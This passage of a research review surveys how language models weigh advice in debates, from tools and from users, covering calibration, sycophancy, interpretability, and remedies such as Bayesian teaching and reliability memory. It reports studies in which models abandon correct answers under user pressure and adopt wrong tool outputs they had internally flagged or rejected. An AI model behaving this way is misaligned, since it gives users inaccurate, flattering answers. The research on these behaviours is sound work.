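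Judgments made with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those made with 60% to 70% confidence. In the three-model example, a vote weighted by confidence would choose the confident model's answer, but the other two would be right about two-thirds of the time if the models' errors were independent.

*Remember and Reweight* (2026) replaces a model's stated confidence with its track record. Each model looks up similar past debates and checks how often a peer's similar responses were correct. It marks the peer's current response as high confidence if that record is good enough, and adds no mark if the record is inconclusive. The method requires past debates with known answers, but it can be used even when a peer's stated confidence is inaccurate.

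### Is the gain from exchange or from aggregation?

A debate produces many answers, and combining many answers usually helps even if no model reads another's. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) controlled for this in debates without confidence scores. Across 23 small open models and four sets of questions, one model alone averaged 80.4% accuracy. Three copies debating for three rounds reached 84.4%, and a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 84.8%. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens. Teams of three different models scored 1.0 point lower when they debated than when they voted over nine separate answers.

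Debate can also make a group abandon a right answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, but groups agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Raising the number of models from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority. By contrast, letting the models retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

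Results from Lin and Hooi suggest that confidence scores might make the exchange itself more useful. In their debates with scores, the more confident model's answer became the final one, which could raise accuracy even if neither model used the scores. But the models' own final answers improved too. Averaged over both partners and all four sets of questions, their accuracy was 72.4% without scores and 75.6% with calibrated stated scores. Choosing the more confident model's answer raised it only slightly further, to 76.3%.

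Most of the gain therefore came from better revisions. However, a model that adopts its peer's answer because the peer is more confident is only doing what a confidence-weighted vote would do, and the results don't include such a vote over the models' first answers for comparison.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, made a similar comparison with 30 pairings of open models on five sets of questions. The models exchanged reasoning but not scores. The researchers kept a model's revised answer only if its confidence had risen by more than a fitted threshold. They then combined the two models' confidences with Bayes' rule, assuming two equally likely options and independent errors. If the models agreed, the method added their log-odds. If they disagreed, it chose the more confident model's answer and used the difference between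 their log-odds as the log-odds for that answer. For example, two models at 80% and 70% give a combined confidence of 90% if they agree and 63% if they disagree.

The models' errors were not independent, so the combined confidence was too high. Multiplying the combined log-odds by a fitted discount, typically 0.65, corrected much of this overconfidence. In the example, the discount lowers 90% to 81% and 63% to 59%. It never changes which answer the method chooses. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.0 to 5.5 points for scores from word probabilities, and from 11.2 to 6.3 points for stated scores.

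The method was better at showing which answers to trust than at producing more right ones. Elahi and colleagues measured average accuracy as the method withheld more and more of its least confident answers, and it beat the better single model by 1.4 to 11.0 points, depending on the question set and the type of score. When it had to answer every question, its correctness score changed by −0.9 to +3.4 points. Ordinary debate lowered that score by 3 to 8 points on four of the five question sets and raised it by 4 on MMLU.

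Almost none of the improvement in confidence required a debate. Combining the models' first answers in the same way, without a debate, came within a median of 0.08 points of the full method for word probabilities and 0.45 for stated scores. Elahi and colleagues call this version substantially less effective, but the differences are tiny. Keeping the debate but reporting only the more confident model's answer and score, without combining the two confidences, was worse than the full method by 4.1 points for word probabilities and 2.1 for stated scores.

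## Why does reliance fail to follow reliability?

Reliance seems to fail to match reliability for at least three reasons. Training can teach a model to follow suggestions whether or not they are reliable. A model may not use a check it is able to do. And a model that answers without reasoning often makes choices that don't fit its own probabilities. Interventions support all three explanations, but mostly in small models or artificial tasks, and they don't show how much each contributes in deployed models.

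### Training that rewards agreement

Suppose a model earns a reward R during training whenever it chooses the answer a hint suggests. Such training usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Let b be the probability that the original model gives the hinted answer when it sees the hint, and p the probability after training. The best policy keeps the other answers in their original proportions, because changing those would add to the penalty without earning any reward. The training therefore maximizes

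R × p − β × [p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − b))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) − log(b/(1 − b)) = R/β.

The log-odds of the hinted answer rise by the same amount however accurate the source is, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the hint is right. With R = 1 and β = 0.6, the rise is 1.67, which raises an answer's probability from 25% to 64%. On a four-option question, that shift would suit a source that is right 64% of the time.

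This result compares a model before and after training, whereas hint experiments compare one trained model's answers with and without a hint. Guo and colleagues, who ran the experiments with professors and dogs, connect the two comparisons with the identity

shift caused by the hint = A + B − C.

A is the original model's response to the hint, B is the change that training makes to the hinted answer's log-odds when the hint is present, and C is the change when it is absent. If training raised the answer's log-odds equally with and without the hint, B and C would cancel.

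One test of this idea used a tiny transformer and 800 artificial four-option questions. One source was right 25% of the time, which is chance, so its hints were worthless. The other was right about 47.5% of the time. The network first learned to respond correctly to both, with a shift of 0 for the worthless source and 1 for the better one. It then received the same reward for following either source, with R = 1 and β = 0.6. After this training, the worthless source influenced the network substantially, though still less than the better source did.

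A uniform reward can therefore explain why a model follows worthless sources, but not why stated accuracy makes so little difference. At the optimum, B is the same for every source, and C is always the same because it involves no hint, so the reward doesn't change the difference between two sources' effects.

The experiment also suggests why hints sway the answers to some questions more than others. In the real models, when the dog's hint had a large effect on a question, the friend's usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. The tiny network developed a similar correlation, about 0.8, between the effects of its two sources. Much of this came from C, because the training also changed the network's answers to questions without hints. Adding C back reduced the correlation to 0.32.

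This experiment is limited as an account of deployed models. The researchers built in the reward for following hints, and they chose the point in training when the network's responses looked most like those of real language models. They say the experiment doesn't establish the cause in those models, whose training rewards they couldn't observe.

### Does real training have this effect?

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the evidence for this was mostly observational and didn't separate the reward's effect from the training algorithm's.

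Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. One test measured how often a model changed a right answer to a wrong one when a user kept objecting:

| Model | Before instruction training | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
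| Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |

The tendency to give in was already strong before instruction training, though those results are the least certain because models at that stage often produce incoherent text, which the researchers had to filter out. Preference training reduced the tendency in two of the three models, including SmolLM3, which also followed hints from dogs. On two other tests, which measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering advice, most of the increase came from training the models to imitate examples. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

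These comparisons show when sycophancy appears, but each stage changes many things at once. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data instead. It measured how often a single objection made models switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Preference training raised this rate from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3 7B.

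In about half of that model's training pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced the rate to 0.6%. The full dataset contained no overt examples of a model wrongly giving in to a user, so the model learned to agree without developers explicitly rewarding agreement.

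The swap shows that the choice of responses caused the change, but it doesn't show that agreement was the cause. The larger Qwen model differs from the smaller one in many ways besides agreement, and the swapped pairs taught the student to prefer worse responses. The effect also depends on the data. Tülu 3's original preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy, but Blank and colleagues more than doubled it by using pairs from the two Qwen models.

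Both studies measured how readily models defer to users, but neither varied how reliable the user was. A tendency to agree with users also can't explain why models often rely on tools more than on people. Kawada and Kellis compared a user who reported what a calculator had shown with one who said "I believe the answer is" followed by the same number. All nine of their arithmetic models adopted the number less often when the user presented it as a personal belief, and the difference was typically about 18 percentage points.

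### Checks that don't affect the answer

A model can also adopt an answer that it rejects when asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis showed this with logic puzzles in which the solver assigns true or false to each variable. Each puzzle has a list of clauses with three conditions each, and at least one condition in every clause must hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

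The researchers gave twelve models proposed solutions that broke at least one clause. In some trials the models had to judge the proposal, with room to write out their work, and in others they had to solve the puzzle after seeing it. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Rejected the proposal when checking | Adopted a proposal it had rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 97% |
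| Ministral-14B | 99.5% | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 100% |

All twelve adopted between 93% and 100% of the proposals that they had rejected.

When solving the puzzle, the models may have skipped the written work of checking a proposal, rather than reached a verdict and ignored it. Successful checking seems to depend on that work, since ten of the twelve models did no better than chance when they had to judge a whole proposal in one word. In related science problems, where models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer.

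The models could also rarely solve the puzzles themselves, so they had little to replace the proposal with. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. Presenting a solution known to be wrong as correct is still a mistake, but it lowers accuracy less than overriding a right answer.

The same gap appeared in problems from physics and molecular biology. In the 18 combinations of model and task where checking was informative, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and in 13 of these they adopted more than 80%. Rejection made a measurable difference mainly when checking was very easy, as in comparing two DNA strands letter by letter.

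Gemma-4-31B was the only model that seemed to benefit from extra work. On circuit and DNA problems, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply briefly. With room to work, it adopted 45% in the third of trials where it wrote least and 21% in the third where it wrote most. The researchers controlled whether the model had room to work, but the model determined how much it wrote, so writing more may not have caused the difference between 45% and 21%.

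### Tracing a suggestion through the network

Kawada and Kellis used *activation patching* to find out how a suggested number reaches the answer in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called a state, at every position in the text. The researchers ran the same arithmetic problem with two different wrong suggestions, copied the state at one position from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer's probability changed.

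Patching the position of the suggested number had the larger effect in the early layers, while patching the position where the answer would appear had the larger effect in the later ones. The two effects were equal about 79% of the way through Llama's 32 layers and 81% of the way through Qwen3-8B's 36. The suggestion's influence therefore moves to the answer's position late, after the model has begun to favor an answer of its own. Patching the answer's position usually changed only the probabilities. It changed which answer was ahead on at most 19% of the problems at any layer.

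Blocking the flow of information from the suggested number to later parts of the text in layers 20 to 28 of Llama changed the log-probability of the suggested answer by 1.43, compared with 0.005 for blocking randomly chosen parts of the question. Across seven models, blocking the suggested number in a similar range of layers removed 39% to 71% of the suggestion's effect.

Llama's adoption rate fell from 86% to 33% when the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, so Llama wasn't just copying any number in the prompt.

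### Why steering moved Gemma but not Llama

Checking the last digit of an arithmetic answer is quick and can rule out some wrong answers. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 138 must be wrong, while 137 passes the check even though the correct answer is 127. In both Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kawada and Kellis found a direction in the model's internal state that separated numbers that passed this check from numbers that failed it. The separation was at least as clear in Llama as in Gemma.

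The researchers then tried *steering*, which means adding some amount of that direction to the model's state while it works. In Gemma, this changed the preference for the suggested number 4.3 times as much as adding a random direction of the same size in one set of problems, and 7.5 times as much in another. Gemma adopted the suggested number 37% of the time at the lowest steering strength and 53% at the highest. Llama's answers barely changed, whichever layer the researchers steered.

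The likely explanation is that both models represent the result of the check, but only Gemma's answer depends on it. Consistent with this, Gemma was more likely to adopt a wrong number that passed the check than one that failed it, when it had assigned the two similar probabilities beforehand. Llama showed no such difference.

The comparison shows that finding information inside a model is weak evidence that the model uses it. The experiment doesn't explain why the two models developed differently. It also doesn't rule out that Llama sometimes uses the check, because Llama could represent the result in a way that this direction doesn't capture. The direction in Gemma might also carry other information that makes a number seem plausible.

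In a further experiment, the researchers divided Llama's state into the part most closely tied to words it might say and the rest. They then swapped each part between runs that had adopted the suggestion and runs that hadn't. Swapping the word-related part left adoption at 47%, while swapping the rest reduced it to zero. Llama's stated judgment of the suggestion changed to match its altered answer only when the researchers asked for it after the answer. The clean split depends on how they divided the state, since with another method each part carried most of the effect.

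### From a probability to a choice

A model can choose poorly because it misjudges a probability or because it fails to act on a correct estimate. Suppose acting is worthwhile only when the probability of some outcome is above 70%, and the true probability is 80%. A model that does nothing has misjudged the probability if it reports 60%, but has failed to act on its own estimate if it reports 80%.

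Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the two errors separately. Models saw a table of past cases and had to judge a new one. In separate requests, the models reported a probability and made a choice under stated costs for false alarms and misses. The researchers then split the regret:

total regret = regret of the choice implied by the reported probability + the rest.

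The table gives both parts as percentages of the largest possible regret, for cases described by three features:

| Model | Little or no reasoning: probability | Little or no reasoning: choice | More reasoning: probability | More reasoning: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

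Reasoning mainly made the GPT and Gemini models' choices fit the probabilities, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices already did without it. Much of the remaining error may come from how the benchmark scored choices. It combined past cases with the same number of features present, but a model could reasonably use only exact matches. When scored on exact matches, GPT-5.5 with reasoning had almost no regret, even with five features.

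To check whether poor estimates caused the errors, Sun and colleagues removed the past cases and gave GPT-5.5 the probability it had reported. Its choice was consistent with that probability 88% of the time without reasoning and 100% of the time with reasoning. The model only had to compare the number with the costs, so its errors without reasoning came from that comparison or from not accepting the number. Similarly, in the earlier prize-box test, Qwen3-8B made good use of stated probabilities only when it could reason.

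### Do reasoning and size close the gap?

More capable models generally act more consistently on their probabilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of many uncertain cases, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, some told the model to act above a given probability, and some offered bets with equivalent payoffs. GPT-5.6 Terra switched choices close to the instructed probability, however the question described the decision. Weaker models switched further from it, and often needed a higher probability to act when the question described the action as a bet.

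A model might act on information that its stated probability leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this. If the stated probability is the belief behind a model's choices, those choices shouldn't help predict the outcome once the probability is known. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar test to the belief they inferred from all of a model's answers, and found mostly small violations in the more capable models.

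That evidence is correlational, because the nine models differ in training as well as capability. The comparisons of one model with and without reasoning are stronger evidence, but none of those tasks included a source with a stated accuracy. A model can act perfectly on its probability estimate even if it gave a source the wrong weight when forming that estimate. As the experiment with the dog's hints showed, reasoning helps only if the model uses it to work out how informative a hint is.

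Size alone doesn't explain the differences either. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same number of parameters, but Kawada and Kellis found that the newer one was about four times as sensitive to the last-digit check when a tool supplied the number. On word problems, it adopted the suggested answer about 25,000 times, compared with 35,000 for the older model. Yet both adopted every broken logic solution they had rejected. In some families, larger models give in to users more often, as with the two Qwen models.

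Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models on several kinds of problem and found that the particular combination of model and subject accounted for 49% to 80% of the variation in how models weighed suggestions. A model that handles suggestions well in arithmetic may therefore handle them badly in logic or biology.

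## What brings reliance closer to reliability?

Three methods have made models respond more to the quality of their information: a short weighting rule in the prompt, training on the guesses of an ideal Bayesian, and a running record of how often each source is right. Instructions to check tool results help less, and training models to resist wrong search results has helped little so far. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models.

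### Discrimination or general distrust?

After a remedy, a model may accept fewer wrong answers because it has learned to tell good sources from bad ones, or only because it trusts every source less. Researchers can tell which by measuring how much the model relies on a weak source and a strong one, before and after the remedy. If it has learned to tell them apart, it should rely less on the weak source and as much as before on the strong one.

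In this invented example, two remedies have the same effect on a receiver's response to a 50% adviser, but not on its response to a 95% adviser. The figures are log-odds shifts on two-option questions:

| Receiver | Shift for 50% adviser | Shift for 95% adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Before any remedy | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| After learning general distrust | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
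| After learning to discriminate | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

General distrust corrects most of the error for the weak adviser but creates an error about as large for the strong adviser. It is the right remedy only when the receiver already distinguishes correctly between sources but moves too far towards all of them.

Many studies compare how a model responds to a source's correct answers and to its wrong ones. This shows how much a remedy hurts performance when the information is right. But a model can do well on this test just by knowing the subject well enough to spot errors, without judging how reliable the source is.

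### Restated facts and a weighting rule

Zhang and colleagues tried to get three Qwen models to use the track records in their binder scenarios by inserting text, with no new evidence, just before the final question. One version was irrelevant text of similar length, as a control. Another restated the facts about each source and report in a paragraph, and a third arranged the same facts as an evidence record, grouped by source.

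The last version added a general rule to the evidence record. Under this rule, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It should not treat repeated reports of one observation as independent confirmation, or decide based only on the order of the text. The rule was the same in every scenario and didn't favor either answer.

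The table shows how far the models' choices changed, in percentage points, when the researchers swapped the two sources' track records:

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Restated facts | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Evidence record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Evidence record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

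Relying less on both sources can't explain the gains in the two larger models, because that would make their answers respond less to a swap. Restating the facts helped, but arranging them as a record added almost nothing. The rule added another 39.2 and 47.2 points. These models could already identify the better source, so they seem to have needed an instruction to use that in their answers.

The remedy doesn't work for every model. Qwen3.5-9B still didn't use track records, although the rule made it respond more to whether two reports came from separate observations. In a related test, adding the exact number of correct reports raised the swap effect to 22 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23 in Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at zero in the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

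The additions also reduced the influence of paragraph order in the two larger models, from 42 and 27 points to about 2 and 1. But irrelevant text alone reduced it to 16 and 12, so much of this improvement did not depend on the content of the additions. In Qwen3.5-9B, every addition made the order matter more.

All three models still answered perfectly when a trusted record settled the question, but that test is too easy to reveal much about side effects. Harder cases showed some. Restating the facts made Qwen3.5-27B 26 points less likely to accept a report that appeared twice than one that appeared once, although repetition should have made no difference. Adding the rule to the evidence record also reduced this model's response to the time of events from 82 to 71 points, still above the original 52.

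### Instructions to check the tools

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on agents with corrupted tools. One was to compare tool results with the agent's own knowledge and the constraints of the task. Another was to verify conflicting results by using tools again, and the third was to tell the user about conflicts and explain the basis for the final answer. The table gives averages over six models:

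| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Report conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: wrong results adopted | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Search: accuracy with correct results | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Sub-agent: wrong claims adopted | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy with correct reports | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Code: wrong outputs adopted | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
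| Code: accuracy with correct outputs | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For search, the instruction to compare prevented 7.8 points of wrong adoptions but cost 3.3 points of accuracy when the results were correct. Even if every prevented adoption became a right answer, the instruction would help only if the share of wrong search results exceeded

3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8) = 30%.

The same calculation gives 31% for the sub-agent. Few people would keep using a search tool that was wrong that often.

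The instruction to verify had a smaller effect on search and sub-agent errors, but it did not clearly reduce accuracy, so it is worth using even with fairly reliable tools if the extra tool calls are cheap. Even with the instruction, agents still adopted 70% of the wrong search results.

These tests didn't vary how reliable a tool was, so they can't show whether the agents learned to distinguish between tools. The same study's tests of reliability labels did vary this, and the agents hardly responded to the labels.

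### Learning from an ideal Bayesian's guesses

Training can teach a model to use evidence without giving it a rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

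Each user has a preference of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and chooses the flight with the highest value of

preference for price × price + preference for duration × duration + ...

There are 5⁴ = 625 possible sets of preferences, or 624 without the one where the user doesn't care about anything. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each choice the user makes, it rules out every set that would have led to a different choice. For example, if the user chooses a cheap ten-hour flight over an expensive four-hour one that is otherwise the same, the assistant can rule out every set where the user cares only about speed. It then averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight that scores best on that average.

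The ideal assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Three small open models were right 37% or 38% of the time after five rounds, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

The researchers trained these models on 6,240 conversations between users and the ideal assistant. The models learned to predict the assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight that the user wanted. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. All the training used flights, so the hotel and shopping columns measure transfer:

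| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ideal assistant's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Right answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ideal assistant's guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
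| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ideal assistant's guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

An ideal assistant's wrong guesses can teach a model more than right answers because the guesses depend only on what the user has revealed so far. In the first round, the right answer depends on preferences the model can't know, so it carries little information about how to use evidence. With unlimited examples, right answers should teach much the same thing, because the best predictions come from the Bayesian probabilities. The guesses may therefore mainly let the model learn from fewer examples.

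The transfer to shopping is the most useful result, because shopping tasks involve real products with long descriptions, and it is hard to specify an ideal assistant for them. Training directly on shopping conversations still worked better.

The gains were less clear with 500 human users. Most people have predictable preferences, such as wanting cheaper flights, so untrained models did well from the start, but these models didn't improve as they saw more choices. The models trained on guesses did improve, and they consistently beat the models trained on right answers.

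This training teaches models to distinguish strong evidence from weak. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about a user's preferences than a choice between flights that differ in every way. The untrained Gemma model didn't respond to this difference, but both trained versions did, and the one trained on guesses responded more.

But the training doesn't teach models to discount unreliable sources. The ideal assistant assumes that every choice perfectly reflects the user's preferences, so one careless choice can make it permanently rule out the user's true preferences. Real people's choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences, and the trained models did better with these people than the ideal assistant they had learned from. To teach models how much to rely on noisy sources, the ideal assistant would have to allow for mistakes.

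The training also seems to narrow the gap between what a model represents and what it does. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, estimated the trained Gemma models' beliefs about users from their internal activity. They put those beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula and checked how often the resulting recommendation matched the ideal assistant's own. For the model trained on guesses, the formula's recommendations matched 86% of the time and the model's actual recommendations matched 84% of the time. For the model trained on right answers, the figures were 78% and 69%, so it left more of its information unused.

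They then inserted different beliefs into each model's internal activity. The model trained on guesses responded as the new belief implied 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model and about 50% by chance.

### Training and steering against wrong results

Other kinds of training have achieved less. For example, training models to exchange confidence scores in debates improved only slightly on a simple vote. Yang and colleagues used three standard methods to train three open models on search questions with a mix of correct and corrupted results. The first method trained the models to imitate successful attempts, including some that had resisted wrong results. The second trained them to prefer a response that resisted a wrong result over one that adopted it. The third rewarded right answers, whether or not the search results were correct.

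| Model and measure | Before | Imitation | Preferences | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B: wrong results adopted | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-30B: accuracy with correct results | 92.8% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: wrong results adopted | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy with correct results | 94.5% | 85.6% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B: wrong results adopted | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
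| Gemma 4 31B: accuracy with correct results | 95.5% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

Only preference training reduced adoption in all three models, but it also slightly lowered each model's accuracy when the search results were correct. Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B worse on both measures. One likely reason for the poor results is that a plausible wrong search result looks just like a correct one. Unless the model already knows the answer, the training gives it little basis for telling them apart.

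The models have internal information about whether a faulty code executor's output is corrupted. A simple classifier could use a model's internal activity after the first output to rank a corrupted output as more suspicious than a correct one over 99% of the time. Yet the models often accepted both kinds of output.

The researchers then steered the models on 100 new problems, using the average difference in activity between corrupted and correct outputs. At a mild strength, this made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer wrong outputs and answer more problems correctly, without losing accuracy when the outputs were correct. The other two models generally adopted fewer wrong outputs too, but their accuracy didn't rise to match. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy even when the outputs were correct.

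That loss is a sign of general distrust, which this kind of steering tends to produce because it pushes the model equally hard whether the output is right or wrong. Steering only when the classifier flags an output would be a more promising way to make the model distrust wrong outputs more than right ones.

### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

A program can do some of the weighing instead. Qiu and colleagues asked untrained models what they believed about a user's preferences, then calculated the best flight from those beliefs. This raised accuracy from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, without any training. It slightly lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy, because the calculation can only be as good as the beliefs it starts from. (The success estimates in *Calibrate-Then-Act* had a similar division of labor, but the model still made the final decision.)

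Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, describe a memory that estimates each adviser's reliability from checked answers. A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. In the simplest case, with one adviser and one kind of question, the memory keeps a score and a variance that represents its uncertainty. After each checked answer,

gain = variance / (1 + variance)

new score = old score + gain × (outcome − old score)

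new variance = old variance × (1 − gain).

The estimated reliability is Φ(score / √(1 + variance)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from a score of 0 and a variance of 1, two right answers and a wrong one give:

| Checked answer | Gain | Score | Variance | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 72% |
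| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59% |

Laplace's rule would give 67%, 75% and 60%. The two methods diverge for long records because the score of a source that is always right approaches 1, and Φ(1) is only 84%. In this simple case, the estimates are therefore more useful for comparing sources than as probabilities.

Each new answer also changes the estimate less as the record grows. After 100 right answers, it would take 100 wrong ones to bring the estimate back to 50%, so a source that suddenly became unreliable would keep much of its influence for a long time.

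The full version also uses the receiver's internal representation of each question and answer, so an adviser can have a high estimate for arithmetic and a low one for law. It makes the receiver pay less attention to advisers with lower estimates. But this adjustment is relative to the best adviser, so it can't protect the receiver when all the advisers are bad. The memory therefore also estimates how accurate the receiver would be with advice:

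T × (accuracy with good advice) + (1 − T) × (accuracy alone − harm from bad advice),

where T is the estimated reliability of the best adviser. The receiver uses the advice only if this is at least as high as its estimated accuracy alone. Suppose good advice makes a receiver 80% accurate and bad advice costs it 10 points. If it is 60% accurate alone, it should use the advice when T is at least 33%. If it is 75% accurate alone, T must be at least 67%.

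Feng and colleagues tested the method with six advisers and replaced a growing share of their answers with misleading ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the harder set of tasks:

| Share of advice replaced | Accuracy alone | With advice, no memory | With BaRe-Mem | Questions where it used advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 25% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 83% |
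| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 75% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 69.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

This is good evidence that the receiver distinguished good advice from bad. It used advice much less often as the advice got worse, but still used it for 90% of questions when none of it had been replaced. In that case, it was also 6.3 points more accurate than without the memory, which general distrust would not produce. Microsoft's Phi-4 showed the same pattern.

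The method's main drawback is that someone or something has to check the advisers' answers, the receiver's own answers and the answers it gives after advice. Checking about 170 questions, 1% of the total, was enough for a clear improvement. The method also needs access to the receiver's internal activity, so users of a closed model can't add the method themselves.

Arithmetic and code with tests are easy to check automatically. Feng and colleagues used the memory to assign subtasks to a team of agents. It worked better than simple success counts even when the lead agent judged the work itself, though exact checks gave better results. Feedback on a news report or a forecast about next year may arrive too late to help with the decision, or never.
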